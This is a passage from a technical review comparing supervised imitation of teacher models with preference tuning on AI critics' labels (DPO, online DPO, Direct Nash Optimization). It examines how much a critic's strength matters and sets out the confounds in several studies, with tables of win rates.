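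Another set of runs replaced GPT-4 with Claude. Each preference pair contained one answer from the policy and one from the teacher that had written the policy's SFT examples. A policy trained on GPT-3.5 answers with GPT-4 feedback was therefore trained on GPT-4's preferences between GPT-3.5's answers and its own, but not on any text written by GPT-4.

AlpacaEval compared each model's responses to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003. The critic also served as the evaluator and received the same instructions in both roles. Sharma and colleagues expected this to favour training on feedback, because DPO then trains the policy on almost exactly what the test measures.

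### Imitation caught up with feedback

GPT-4's feedback raised the win rate of most policies by more than 10 points over GPT-3.5 imitation, and Claude's feedback produced similar gains. The exception was Llama 7B, which gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. Taken alone, these results suggest that strong critics improve fine-tuning.

Policies that imitated GPT-4 did as well as or better than policies that learned from GPT-4's feedback, for every base model and without any preference labels. The same was true for Claude. When GPT-4 wrote both the examples and the labels, feedback brought little or no improvement over imitating GPT-4 on all the prompts.

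Sharma and colleagues concluded that AI feedback clearly beats SFT only when the base model is strong enough and the teacher is weaker than the critic. If they are right, the critic in recipes like Zephyr's mostly makes up for poor examples, and a developer with access to GPT-4 could have had GPT-4 write the example answers instead.

The evidence for the last step is uneven. The runs with GPT-4 as both teacher and critic covered several base models, but the matching run with Claude used only Llama 7B, which had responded poorly to GPT-4's feedback, so its null result only weakly supports a general rule.

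Imitation might do so well because a full answer demonstrates the content, order and level of detail, while a label only identifies the better of two answers, which is at most one bit of information. A critic can also only choose among the answers it gets, so a policy with mediocre answers can gain less from perfect labels than from imitating a good teacher, as a simulation in the same paper illustrates.

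Sharma and colleagues did not extend the conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, and a hurried annotator may well write a worse answer than they would choose. Training on human preferences can therefore improve on training on human examples. GPT-4 writes a long, careful answer as readily as a short one, so training on its preferences adds less to training on its examples.

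DPO itself might explain the result, since it learns from a fixed set of pairs. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the GPT-3.5 condition on Mistral 7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. Their reward model matched GPT-4's choice on 84 percent of held-out pairs. Across five settings, PPO changed the win rate by −0.9 to +3.36 points, while DPO raised it by 14.43. Imitating GPT-4 beat PPO by roughly 20 points.

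Imitation still outperformed feedback under PPO, but the PPO runs were probably not a fair test of reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters to save computation, and they suspect that their limited budget lowered the result. The reward model may also have been at a disadvantage, because it was trained on pairs in which GPT-3.5 had written one of the answers, but during PPO it scored only the policy's answers.

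### Which policies can learn from a good critic

Llama 7B may have gained little because its answers were poor material for comparison, or because the model was bad at learning from comparisons. To test these explanations, Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, so that each model also trained on pairs built from the other's answers. The table gives the AlpacaEval win rates.

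| Policy | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Each policy's result was 2.6 points higher with Mistral's data than with Llama's, which is only about one standard error of the difference. The gap between the two policies was 23.5 points with either dataset.

Mistral 7B was the better model before any feedback, so the 23.5-point gap overstates the difference in what the two models learned. If the 14.43-point improvement in the PPO comparison belongs to the same Mistral run, Mistral started at about 56.7 percent and gained almost 12 points even when trained on Llama's data. Llama's answers were evidently good enough to learn from, so the problem was Llama's ability to learn from them.

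GPT-4 labelled the pairs in all four runs. A good critic and usable pairs are therefore not enough, because the policy must also be able to turn the labels into better answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this ability depends on what the base model learned in pretraining, but they didn't measure it. One answer in each pair presumably still came from GPT-3.5, so the exchange was also incomplete.

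*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) offers a way to predict which policies will struggle with DPO. The study trained small models on a teacher's correct solutions to mathematics problems, either by imitation or by DPO, which contrasted them with incorrect solutions. DPO matched or beat imitation for most of the models but barely changed Gemma 2 2B's score. The study relates such failures to low *support*, meaning that the base model gives the chosen answers a low average log-probability. A round of SFT before DPO helped the low-support models but changed the scores of Qwen2.5 1.5B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 4B by at most three points in either direction.

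Zephyr's failed run without SFT looks like an extreme case of the same problem. That policy hadn't learned the format of a conversation, so after answering it printed the markers that separate speakers' turns. Better preferences from GPT-4 would not have fixed this. For a policy with low support, it is probably better to improve the first stage of training before the critic.

### The missing weak critic

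The title of Sharma and colleagues' paper promises an evaluation of AI feedback, and their conclusion is about the gap between teacher and critic. But they varied that gap from one side only. Both of their critics were among the strongest models of the time. Laid out by teacher and critic, the results for most base models look like this:

| | GPT-3.5 as critic | GPT-4 as critic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 as teacher | not tested | gain of over 10 points |
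| GPT-4 as teacher | not tested | little or no gain |

The right-hand column fits two explanations equally well. One is that feedback helps when the critic is better than the teacher. The other is that feedback from any competent critic helps a policy that still has a lot to learn, and the policies that had imitated GPT-4 had little left to gain on this test. For the top left cell, the first explanation implies that GPT-3.5's feedback should do almost nothing for a policy that has imitated GPT-3.5, while the second implies that it should still help.

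Some evidence from other setups suggests there is room for improvement. Lee and colleagues found that a critic no larger than the policy still improved its summaries. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that preference tuning can succeed even when the chosen answers are weak, because the policy learns from the difference between the two answers in a pair. Neither result comes from the ShareGPT setup, where the missing combination of teacher and critic remains untested. Without that test, the experiment can't show how much would be lost by replacing GPT-4 with a cheaper critic.

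### Two ways the comparison may have favoured imitation

Using GPT-4 as both critic and evaluator was meant to favor policies trained on its feedback, but it may have given a bigger advantage to policies trained to imitate its answers, by overrating them. Li and colleagues found that preference leakage is much stronger when a policy has imitated the evaluator's answers than when it has learned only from the evaluator's preferences.

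The tuning was also unequal. Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT, but they used one learning rate and one value of β for every DPO run. In later experiments, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, found that switching between two learning rates changed win rates by 5 to 10 points. DPO might have done somewhat better relative to SFT with a search of the same size.

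Neglecting the SFT baseline is the more common fault, though, and the general warning from Sharma and colleagues has held up on that point. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reproduced an SFT baseline from earlier work on mathematical reasoning, using its published settings, and got an average score of 48.3. Better settings alone raised this to 53.8. A new method that beats the original baseline by five points may therefore be no better than SFT with better settings.

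### A matched teacher with repeated feedback

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a rebuttal of Sharma and colleagues' paper, and it appeared two months after the first version of that paper. It used GPT-4 Turbo as teacher, critic and evaluator, so there was no gap between teacher and critic. The policy was Orca-2.5, a version of Mistral 7B that had already been through SFT.

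Their method repeats DPO in rounds. In each round, the policy writes five answers to every prompt, GPT-4 Turbo writes one, and GPT-4 Turbo scores all six on a six-point scale. In each pair, the chosen answer must score at least 5 and the rejected one at least 2 points lower, or 1 point lower if the policy wrote the chosen answer. After training on these pairs, the policy starts the next round with new prompts and some of the old pairs.

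The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled rate corrects statistically for the evaluator's liking for long answers.

| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5, starting point | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| DPO on a fixed set of pairs | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| Repeated rounds, teacher's answer always chosen | 16.1% | 16.2% |
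| Repeated rounds, only pairs in which the critic prefers the teacher's answer | 19.2% | 21.6% |
| Repeated rounds, all pairs | 25.0% | 22.6% |

Training a model to imitate GPT-4 Turbo added about one point, while training it on GPT-4 Turbo's preferences added between 9 and 18 points, depending on the method and the measure. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that feedback adds little when the teacher and critic are the same model.

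The different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement. Sharma and colleagues began with base models, which could learn a lot from good examples. Orca-2.5 had already learned to follow instructions, and SFT tends to bring most of its benefit early. The evaluations also used different opponents. A well-trained policy of the time won most comparisons against text-davinci-003 (Zephyr won about 90 percent), so further improvement was difficult to detect. Win rates against GPT-4 Turbo had plenty of room to rise.

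The SFT baseline was also weaker than it could have been. Orca-2.5 reached a length-controlled win rate of 15.9 percent after two more passes over its original training data, compared with 11.6 percent after imitating GPT-4 Turbo on the UltraFeedback prompts. Over the stronger baseline, DPO on fixed pairs gained 3.6 points and the full method gained 6.7. Feedback still does better than SFT, but by a much smaller margin than over the weaker baseline.

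### What the critic adds to the teacher's answers

The preference pairs include the teacher's answers, so some of the benefit of "feedback" may come from imitating the teacher. The last three rows of the table help to separate the two effects, because all three methods used GPT-4 Turbo's answers. When Rosset and colleagues always marked the teacher's answer as the winner, without using a critic, the length-controlled rate was 16.2 percent. It rose to 21.6 percent when a critic rejected the pairs in which the teacher's answer wasn't clearly better. Adding the pairs in which the policy's own answer won raised the length-controlled rate by only one more point, but the uncorrected rate by nearly six.

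So the critic's judgement added something beyond the teacher's text, and by the length-controlled measure most of the benefit came from rejecting bad pairs. Rosset and colleagues trained with only one critic, so their results don't show how good a critic has to be to do this. They credit GPT-4 Turbo's quality for their policy's lead over a 70-billion-parameter model that had acted as its own critic, but the two projects differed in too many other ways for that comparison to be strong evidence.

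Tsai and colleagues rebuilt the method and ran it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with GPT-4o as teacher, critic and evaluator. They also tried leaving the teacher's answers out of the pairs. The win rates here are against GPT-4o.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| Teacher's answer always chosen | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
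| No teacher answers in the pairs | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Only pairs in which the critic prefers the teacher's answer | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |

The full method gained 12.2 points on the length-controlled measure. Training on GPT-4o's preferences alone, without the teacher's answers, gained 5.3, which is 6.9 points less. Sharma and colleagues also got better policies when they put a teacher answer in each pair. But leaving the teacher out lowered the uncorrected win rate by less than one point. The full method's answers were about twice as long as those of the policy trained without teacher answers, and Tsai and colleagues had not checked whether the length correction works for answers that long. They also trained each version only once. The result is suggestive, but it would be rash to use it to divide the credit between teacher and critic.

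Their counts of the selected pairs reveal more about the critic. In the first round with Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, 27,466 pairs contained one answer from GPT-4o and one from the policy, and GPT-4o as critic preferred its own in 91 percent of them. With Mistral 7B Instruct as the policy, the figure was 95 percent. These figures may overstate how often GPT-4o's answer was better, because GPT-4o was judging its own answer, which always came last in the list. Still, a much weaker critic could have produced nearly the same labels by recognizing which answer came from the stronger model.

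The matched condition in Sharma and colleagues' experiment had the same structure. GPT-4 compared its own answers with those of a freshly trained policy only once, at the start. If its verdicts were as lopsided as those in Tsai and colleagues' first round, few comparisons depended on the critic's judgment and DPO mostly pushed the policy towards GPT-4's text, which would explain why the outcome resembled plain imitation.

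Llama's answers win more often as the policy improves. By the third round, they won 56 percent of the selected pairs against GPT-4o's, and which model wrote an answer no longer determined the verdict. A critic's skill should matter more at this point than in a single round of labelling, where the two answers usually differ widely in quality.

Tsai and colleagues did not run SFT on GPT-4o's own answers, as they note, citing Sharma and colleagues, so their results do not settle the dispute over matched teachers. Their SFT baseline imitated the top-rated answers in UltraFeedback, many of which came from models weaker than the policy, and its score fell from 31.7 to 24.0 percent after ten passes.

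The results do show that a poor response to feedback isn't a lasting trait of the Llama family. In the main runs, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained 13.6 length-controlled points and Mistral 7B Instruct gained 11.7. Mistral's average answer also grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters, so part of its gain may come from an effect of length that the correction didn't remove.

### When a stronger teacher is no help

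Sharma and colleagues' results imply that example answers should come from the strongest model available. This advice worked for base models in 2023. Policies today usually start out stronger, and several recent experiments suggest that the advice has limits.

*Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) fine-tuned two capable coding models on solutions from Claude, Codex and Grok. On a set of basic programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 76.7 percent to between 69.3 and 74.0, depending on the teacher, and the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 82.0 to between 77.3 and 80.0. On harder competition problems, imitating all three teachers cut the score from 5.9 to 2.9 percent. Reinforcement learning on the same problems, rewarded by automatic tests of the code, raised the score from 5.9 to 7.4 percent, and a longer run peaked at 8.8. These percentages would fit a test of only 68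 problems, with the model going from four solved to six at its peak, so the gain is much less certain than the damage from imitation. The reward also came from running the code, which is more reliable than any critic model's judgment.

The strongest teacher doesn't necessarily produce the best policy either. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) fine-tuned copies of the same model on several teachers' answers to identical questions, then tested them on CL-bench, which measures how well a model uses new information in its prompt. Kimi-K3 scored highest of the teachers, at 27.0, but produced the worst policy, at 19.7. Qwen3.8-2.4T scored 23.9 and produced the best policy, at 22.8. If Sharma and colleagues had used a pair of teachers like these, they would have found that SFT looked worse with the stronger teacher.

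After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the policies in that study scored about the same on CL-bench whichever teacher they had started with. On a related test that was less like the training tasks, the policy that had started from Qwen's answers still scored 13.8, while the one that had started from GLM-5.2's scored 9.1. Later training can thus make up for a poor teacher on the tasks it covers but leave a gap on others. *DistiLLM-2* (2025) also found that the first stage has a lasting effect, since replacing ordinary SFT with a better method of learning from the teacher gave higher scores after DPO.

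Imitation (SFT) and preference training (DPO) can also perform about equally well on matched data. *Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation* (2026) compares them in speech synthesis, where a speech recogniser checks whether the generated audio contains the right words. The failure rate was 9.6 percent after SFT and 8.3 percent after DPO, a difference well within the margin of error. Both did better when the model generated new samples between rounds of training, with one failure in 78 for DPO and two in 78 for SFT. These counts are too small to establish the improvement, but they suggest that fresh data from the current policy may matter more than the choice between imitation and preferences.

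## Experiments that replace the critic in preference tuning

Sharma and colleagues never tried a weak critic, so their results can't show how much a strong one helps. Measuring that requires changing only the source of the labels while keeping the prompts, answers, policy and training method the same. Four groups have come fairly close to this with DPO, and their results differ widely. In one experiment, a larger critic more than doubled the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent. In another, a critic with 125 million parameters did at least as well as GPT-4. A third group got equally good results from GPT-4o and from a rule that ignores the text of the answers.

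### Larger critics in online DPO

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the oldest of these studies, reports the biggest effect. It used the critic throughout training. At each step, the current policy generates two answers to a prompt, the critic scores them in both orders, and the average scores determine which answer counts as chosen before an ordinary DPO update. This method is online DPO, whereas offline DPO uses a fixed set of pairs.

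The policy was the extra-small version of PaLM 2, trained to summarise Reddit posts. The critics were the extra-small, small and large versions of PaLM 2. Lee and colleagues had already measured how often these three sizes agreed with human choices on summaries. Google's Gemini Pro was the evaluator. The table lists the agreement figures alongside the win rates of the trained policies.

| Critic | Agreement with people | Wins against SFT starting point | Wins against offline DPO on human labels | Wins against RLHF |
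|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-small | 62.7% | 82.3% | 35.8% | 50.4% |
| Small | 73.8% | 86.9% | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| Large | 78.0% | 95.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% |

Training with feedback from a critic no bigger than the policy matched reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human preferences (RLHF) and greatly improved on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Only the large critic produced a policy that clearly beat offline direct preference optimization (DPO).

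The critics' agreement figures would have predicted these results poorly. Switching from the small critic to the large one raised agreement much less than switching from extra-small to small, but it improved training much more. The trained model's odds of beating the SFT model were 4.7 to 1 with the extra-small critic, 6.7 to 1 with the small one, and 20 to 1 with the large one. One possible reason is that people often disagree about summaries, so no critic can get near 100 percent agreement. A 4-point gain close to the achievable limit may therefore remove a large share of the avoidable errors. The online method could also amplify small differences between critics, because a critic's mistakes change the policy, which then writes the next answers that critic judges.

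Gemini Pro may have shared the large critic's preferences, but human ratings suggest that this doesn't fully explain the result. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the policy trained with the large critic 3.95, the one trained with the extra-small critic 3.41, and offline DPO 3.46. Length is harder to rule out as an explanation, because training with the large critic produced much longer summaries, which both people and models tend to prefer. Guo and colleagues found that these summaries still beat those of offline DPO, RLHF and RLAIF at equal length, but they didn't include the policies trained with smaller critics in that comparison.

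They repeated part of the comparison with a larger policy, PaLM 2 Small, on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. With the extra-small critic, the policy won 77.4 percent of comparisons against its starting point and 59.4 percent against offline DPO. With the large critic, those figures rose to 92.2 and 89.3 percent. The large critic's advantage therefore also held on a task other than summarization and with a larger policy.

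A critic's instructions can matter as much as its size. When Guo and colleagues told the large critic to prefer helpful and very short answers, the policy's average answer shrank from about 120 tokens to about 40, and its human rating on the helpfulness task fell from 4.08 to 3.26. The SFT model scored 3.19, so the new instructions removed nearly all of the measured gain from a strong critic.

PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and its extra-small version was a very erratic judge. The size of the gap is therefore specific to the models of that time, although the method is still in use.

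### Small critics that learned from human labels

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, found that critic size had almost no effect. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies in a conversation. After removing long examples, they split 100,000 pairs in half. They trained the critics on the human labels in the first half, used the critics to label the second half, and trained the policy on those new labels.

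Tao and Li trained each small critic with SFT and DPO on the human-labelled half, then compared the implicit scores it gave the two answers (β times the log-ratio in the DPO loss). The answer with the higher score became the chosen one, so the small critics never wrote a verdict. GPT-4, by contrast, received only a written prompt and had no training on the dataset.

The policy in the main comparison was OPT-1.3B, an open model from 2022. An average "gold reward" measured the quality of its answers to test prompts.

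| Source of the labels | Preparation for judging | Gold reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | training on human labels | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | training on human labels | 4.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | training on human labels | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | prompt only | 4.52 |
| People | | 4.63 |

The gold reward comes from a separate reward model with 7 billion parameters and has no natural unit. The untuned policy scored about 2.2. Tuning roughly doubled that score with every source of labels, and the best and worst sources differed by 0.39.

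That difference is probably too small to rank the critics. Tao and Li repeated the runs for OPT-125M and for human labels with five other random splits of the data. The averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14, respectively. The standard deviation between runs is therefore about 0.35, and the whole range in the table is hardly wider than that.

Even if the lead over GPT-4 is real, it doesn't show that a tiny model judges better in general. OPT-125M was trained on about 50,000 examples of what these crowd workers liked, while GPT-4 had to infer their standards from instructions. The reward model that supplied the gold reward was also trained on preference data, so it may give higher scores to policies whose critics were trained in a similar way. The experiment supports the narrower claim that, after the same training on human labels, OPT-125M was about as useful a critic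 as Llama 3 8B, which has 64 times as many parameters.

Before DPO, the policy went through SFT on the answers the critic had chosen, so changing the critic changed both the SFT examples and the DPO preferences. This makes the near-tie more striking, since a bad critic could have harmed the policy at both stages.

The advantage over human labels was somewhat more robust than the one over GPT-4. Labels from an OPT-125M critic led to a higher gold reward than human labels at all four policy sizes, from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and two other reward models also scored the critic-trained policies higher in seven of eight comparisons. However, when GPT-4 compared the policies' answers on 100 prompts, it rated them about equally good. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which uses a weak model to annotate pairs for a stronger policy, also reports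 that a weak model's labels can be more effective than human ones.

The policy mattered far more than the critic. With labels from OPT-125M, the gold reward rose from 4.84 for the 1.3-billion-parameter policy to 6.91 for the 13-billion-parameter policy.

### The same error rate with different results

OPT-125M matched the human labels on only 60.6 percent of pairs. If the errors on the other 39.4 percent were random, the average gradient at the start of DPO would be about a fifth as large as with perfect labels (0.5 − 0.394 = 0.106, compared with 0.5).

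Tao and Li tested this by flipping human labels at random until the labels had the same error rate as the critic. They also trained policies on only the pairs where the label contradicted the human choice.

| Labels | Match with human labels | Gold reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's labels, all pairs | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Random flips, all pairs | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Critic's labels, only pairs where it contradicted people | 0% | 4.01 |
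| Random flips, only the flipped pairs | 0% | 1.53 |

Two sets of labels with the same accuracy led to policies almost one point apart, more than twice the range between the five sources of labels. Labels that contradicted people on every pair still improved the policy when they came from the critic. When the contradictions were random, the policy ended up worse than the untuned model.

The critic's errors did less harm because they fell on pairs where the label hardly mattered. Where the critic and people agreed, the chosen answer had a gold reward 2.27 higher than the rejected one. Where they disagreed, the critic's choice had a gold reward only 0.36 lower on average, and in 44.3 percent of these cases its reward was higher. Tao and Li also asked GPT-4 to judge each of 100 pairs of both kinds ten times. On the pairs where the critic had disagreed with people, GPT-4 gave its more frequent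 verdict 66 percent of the time on average, compared with about 62 percent for the more frequent side in ten tosses of a fair coin.

An agreement percentage doesn't measure how much worse the wrongly chosen answers are, which is the most important fact about a critic's errors in training. A critic that makes mistakes only on near-ties can train a policy well despite low agreement, while one with higher agreement may do more damage if it sometimes prefers a very bad answer.

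Label quality still matters. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) replaced the labels in HH-RLHF with the output of a probe, a lightweight classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Four human raters compared the resulting policies. With DPO, the policies trained on the probe's labels were worse than those trained on the original labels but clearly better than those trained on random ones.

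The loss function seems to matter too. In the same ratings, the probe's labels did better than the original ones when the policy was trained with IPO (identity preference optimization), a close relative of DPO. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the chosen and rejected answers grows, whereas IPO sets a finite target for the margin and penalises margins above it. IPO is therefore less likely to keep pushing the policy toward a wrong label. This could explain why DPO was more sensitive to noisy labels, but the human comparison covers only a few small models.

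### A rule that never reads the answers

Even Tao and Li's smallest critic processed the text, but Geng, Ivison and colleagues used no critic in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They had two small models answer each prompt and always labelled the larger model's answer as the better one.

Geng and colleagues compared this rule with Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. In the original recipe, many models answer the prompts, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o scores the answers, which costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter model after SFT, but took the chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

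This replacement changes both the answers and the labels, so by itself it isn't a test of the critic. GPT-4o then labeled the same Qwen answers. It agreed with the size rule on 80.5 percent of pairs, so training on its labels isolates the effect of the 19.5 percent where they disagreed. The evaluation used 11 standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding and other skills. AlpacaEval 2 results are in a separate column here.

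| Preference data | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 12.2 | 61.7 |
| Qwen answers, size rule | 36.1 | 66.1 |
| Qwen answers, GPT-4o labels | 29.9 | 66.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 32.8 | 66.1 |

Across the ten other tests, GPT-4o's labels gave an average score only 0.1 points higher than the size rule's, but the gap was larger on some individual tests. With GPT-4o's labels, the model scored 4.7 points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but 2.9 points lower on a set of hard reasoning problems.

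On AlpacaEval 2, the policy trained with the rule scored 6.2 points higher than the one trained on GPT-4o's labels, and Geng and colleagues attribute the gap to length. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o prefers long answers, and the benchmark corrects for length.

The choice of dataset may have helped the size rule a little. Geng and colleagues built several datasets, found the one that worked best with the rule, and had GPT-4o relabel only that one. They might have seen a larger benefit from GPT-4o on a dataset where the rule had worked poorly.

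A fixed rule also can't account for ways in which the larger model is worse. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, meaning that trick prompts more often get it to comply with harmful requests. Training on the Qwen pairs lowered the policy's average score for resisting jailbreaks from 90.1 to 74.7, while training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy picked up the larger Qwen model's weakness. That can't be the full explanation, because pairs from two Llama models also lowered the score, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama was more resistant than the smaller one. Geng and colleagues suggest that the prompts also contributed.

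### How two weak answers can teach a stronger policy

An 8-billion-parameter policy can learn from the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model that is no better than itself, provided it learns from preferences between answers rather than by imitation. In a preliminary experiment, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all answers from models at least as good as Llama 3.2 3B. SFT on the best remaining answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on pairs of the same answers raised it to 64.5.

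A toy experiment illustrates the reason. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. The experiment tried to make it write more of these sections, using only examples that had fewer than 5.9.

| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
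| DPO, both answers with 3 sections | 6.1 |

SFT pulls the policy towards the example, so training on an example with three sections reduces the number of sections the policy writes. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, so the effects of what they share largely cancel out. When the preferred answer has three sections and the rejected one has two, the remaining difference pushes the policy towards more sections. The policy kept adding headings until nearly every word was one. Reversing the labels almost eliminated the headings, so the experiment also shows the danger of a consistent error.

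For a simple kind of model, Geng and colleagues proved that this works. In logistic regression, a model is a list of numbers θ, and it labels an input x as 1 if the product θ·x is at least zero and as 0 otherwise. Let θ* be the correct model, let θ_c be a mediocre one and θ_r a worse one. The policy learns to prefer the label y_c from the mediocre model to the label y_r from the worse one. For each input, the update is proportional to (y_c − y_r)x, which is zero whenever the two models agree. Averaged over random inputs, it comes to

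$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_c-y_r)\,x\big]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}\right)$$

where the bars denote the length of a vector. Write α_c for the cosine of the angle between θ_c and θ*, and α_r for the same with θ_r. A higher cosine means a more accurate model. The part of the update that points towards θ* is proportional to α_c − α_r, and this is positive whenever the first model is more accurate than the second, however bad both may be.

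Suppose the two models are right 70 and 60 percent of the time. Their cosines are 0.59 and 0.31, so the useful part of the update is proportional to 0.28. The rest consists of the two models' errors, which could reinforce the policy's own errors. This is unlikely with many parameters, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. In Geng and colleagues' example, the policy is already right 80 percent of the time, and with more than 2,000 parameters, at least 90 percent of such pairs of weaker models would improve it. The improvement holds for a limited amount of training, after which the policy starts to absorb the errors.

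Individual labels may often be wrong in this setting. A better critic would correct some of them, but the policy improves without the corrections as long as the preferred model is right more often on average.

The theorem holds only partly for language models. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets by pairing answers from Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. The policy improved more as the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers grew, but only up to a gap of about 0.55 points. The original Tülu 3 data also has a larger gap than that, which may be why its expensive answers and labels brought no further gain.

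Preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made the policy worse. Both answers in such a pair are much better than the policy can write, and DPO lowered the probability of both. The rule of preferring the larger model's answer may also have been wrong more often on these close pairs, where a real critic would have helped most, but Geng and colleagues did not have GPT-4o relabel them.

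### Open-weight critics in place of GPT-4o

In 2024 experiments, Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with large open-weight models as the critic in their repeated rounds of DPO. Llama 3.1 70B labelled answers for Llama 3.1 8B, and Mistral Large (123 billion parameters) labelled them for Mistral 7B. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o after each round.

| | Llama 8B, GPT-4o as critic | Llama 8B, Llama 70B as critic | Mistral 7B, GPT-4o as critic | Mistral 7B, Mistral Large as critic |
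|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 31.7% | 31.7% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Round 1 | 39.0% | 37.4% | 9.9% | 16.4% |
| Round 2 | 41.6% | 40.0% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| Round 3 | 45.3% | 40.1% | 18.4% | 16.3% |

By the end, Llama had gained 62 percent as much with the open-weight critics as with GPT-4o, and Mistral had gained 82 percent as much. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the rating step doesn't need a proprietary model, and the results support that.

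The percentages vary with the metric and the opponent. The Llama run kept about 94 percent of the gain when win rate was not corrected for length, and 45 percent of the length-controlled gain when the opponent was an older version of GPT-4. For Mistral, the result depends on when training stops. After one round, Mistral Large was well ahead of GPT-4o as a critic, but its policy's answers had also grown to an average of 8,264 characters, compared with 2,424. Each configuration ran only once, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

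A more serious problem is that this comparison may change more than the critic. In every round, the candidates include a "gold" answer from a stronger model. GPT-4o wrote it in the runs with GPT-4o as critic, but Tsai and colleagues have no record of which model wrote it in the others. If the open-weight critics wrote it, the source of the gold answers changed along with the critic. That could easily account for the difference in results, because leaving out the gold answers in a separate set of runs lowered Llama's score by 6.9 points, more than the 5.2-point gap between the two critics.

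GPT-4o was also the evaluator throughout, so preference leakage may have raised the scores it gave to policies trained on its own preferences, and perhaps on its own answers. The true gap between the critics could therefore be smaller than the measured one.

Both replacement critics were many times larger than the policy, so the study compares strong critics with each other. The results are somewhat reassuring for a developer who wants to avoid GPT-4o, but they provide little evidence about how well a critic with 8 billion parameters would do.

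### Why the studies disagree

The table puts the critic swaps from the four studies side by side.

| Study | Policy | Critics | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | PaLM 2 Extra-small | PaLM 2 Extra-small, Small, Large | 36, 47 and 82% wins against offline DPO | Longer answers with the large critic |
| Tao and Li | OPT-1.3B | OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 | Gold reward of 4.84, 4.78, 4.91 and 4.52 | Only GPT-4 had no training on human labels |
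| Geng and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B after SFT | Size rule, GPT-4o | 66.1 and 66.2 on ten tests | Dataset chosen for its results with the size rule |
| Tsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B | Gains of 13.6 and 8.4 points | Unknown source of the gold answers |
| Tsai and colleagues | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o, Mistral Large | Gains of 11.7 and 9.5 points | Unknown source of the gold answers |

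The origin of the answer pairs probably explains most of the disagreement. Geng and colleagues paired answers from two models of different ability, so the label was largely predictable from which model wrote each answer. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, both answers came from the same policy at the same moment, so model size could not separate them and all the information in the label had to come from the critic's reading. A strong critic can contribute much more in that case.

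The runs with Llama 8B fit this account. In the first round, most comparisons between GPT-4o's answer and the policy's were lopsided, and the policies trained with the two critics scored only 1.7 points apart. By the third round, the policy's answers were competitive and the gap was 5.2 points. But there was only one run per critic, and the Mistral runs began with a large gap in the other direction.

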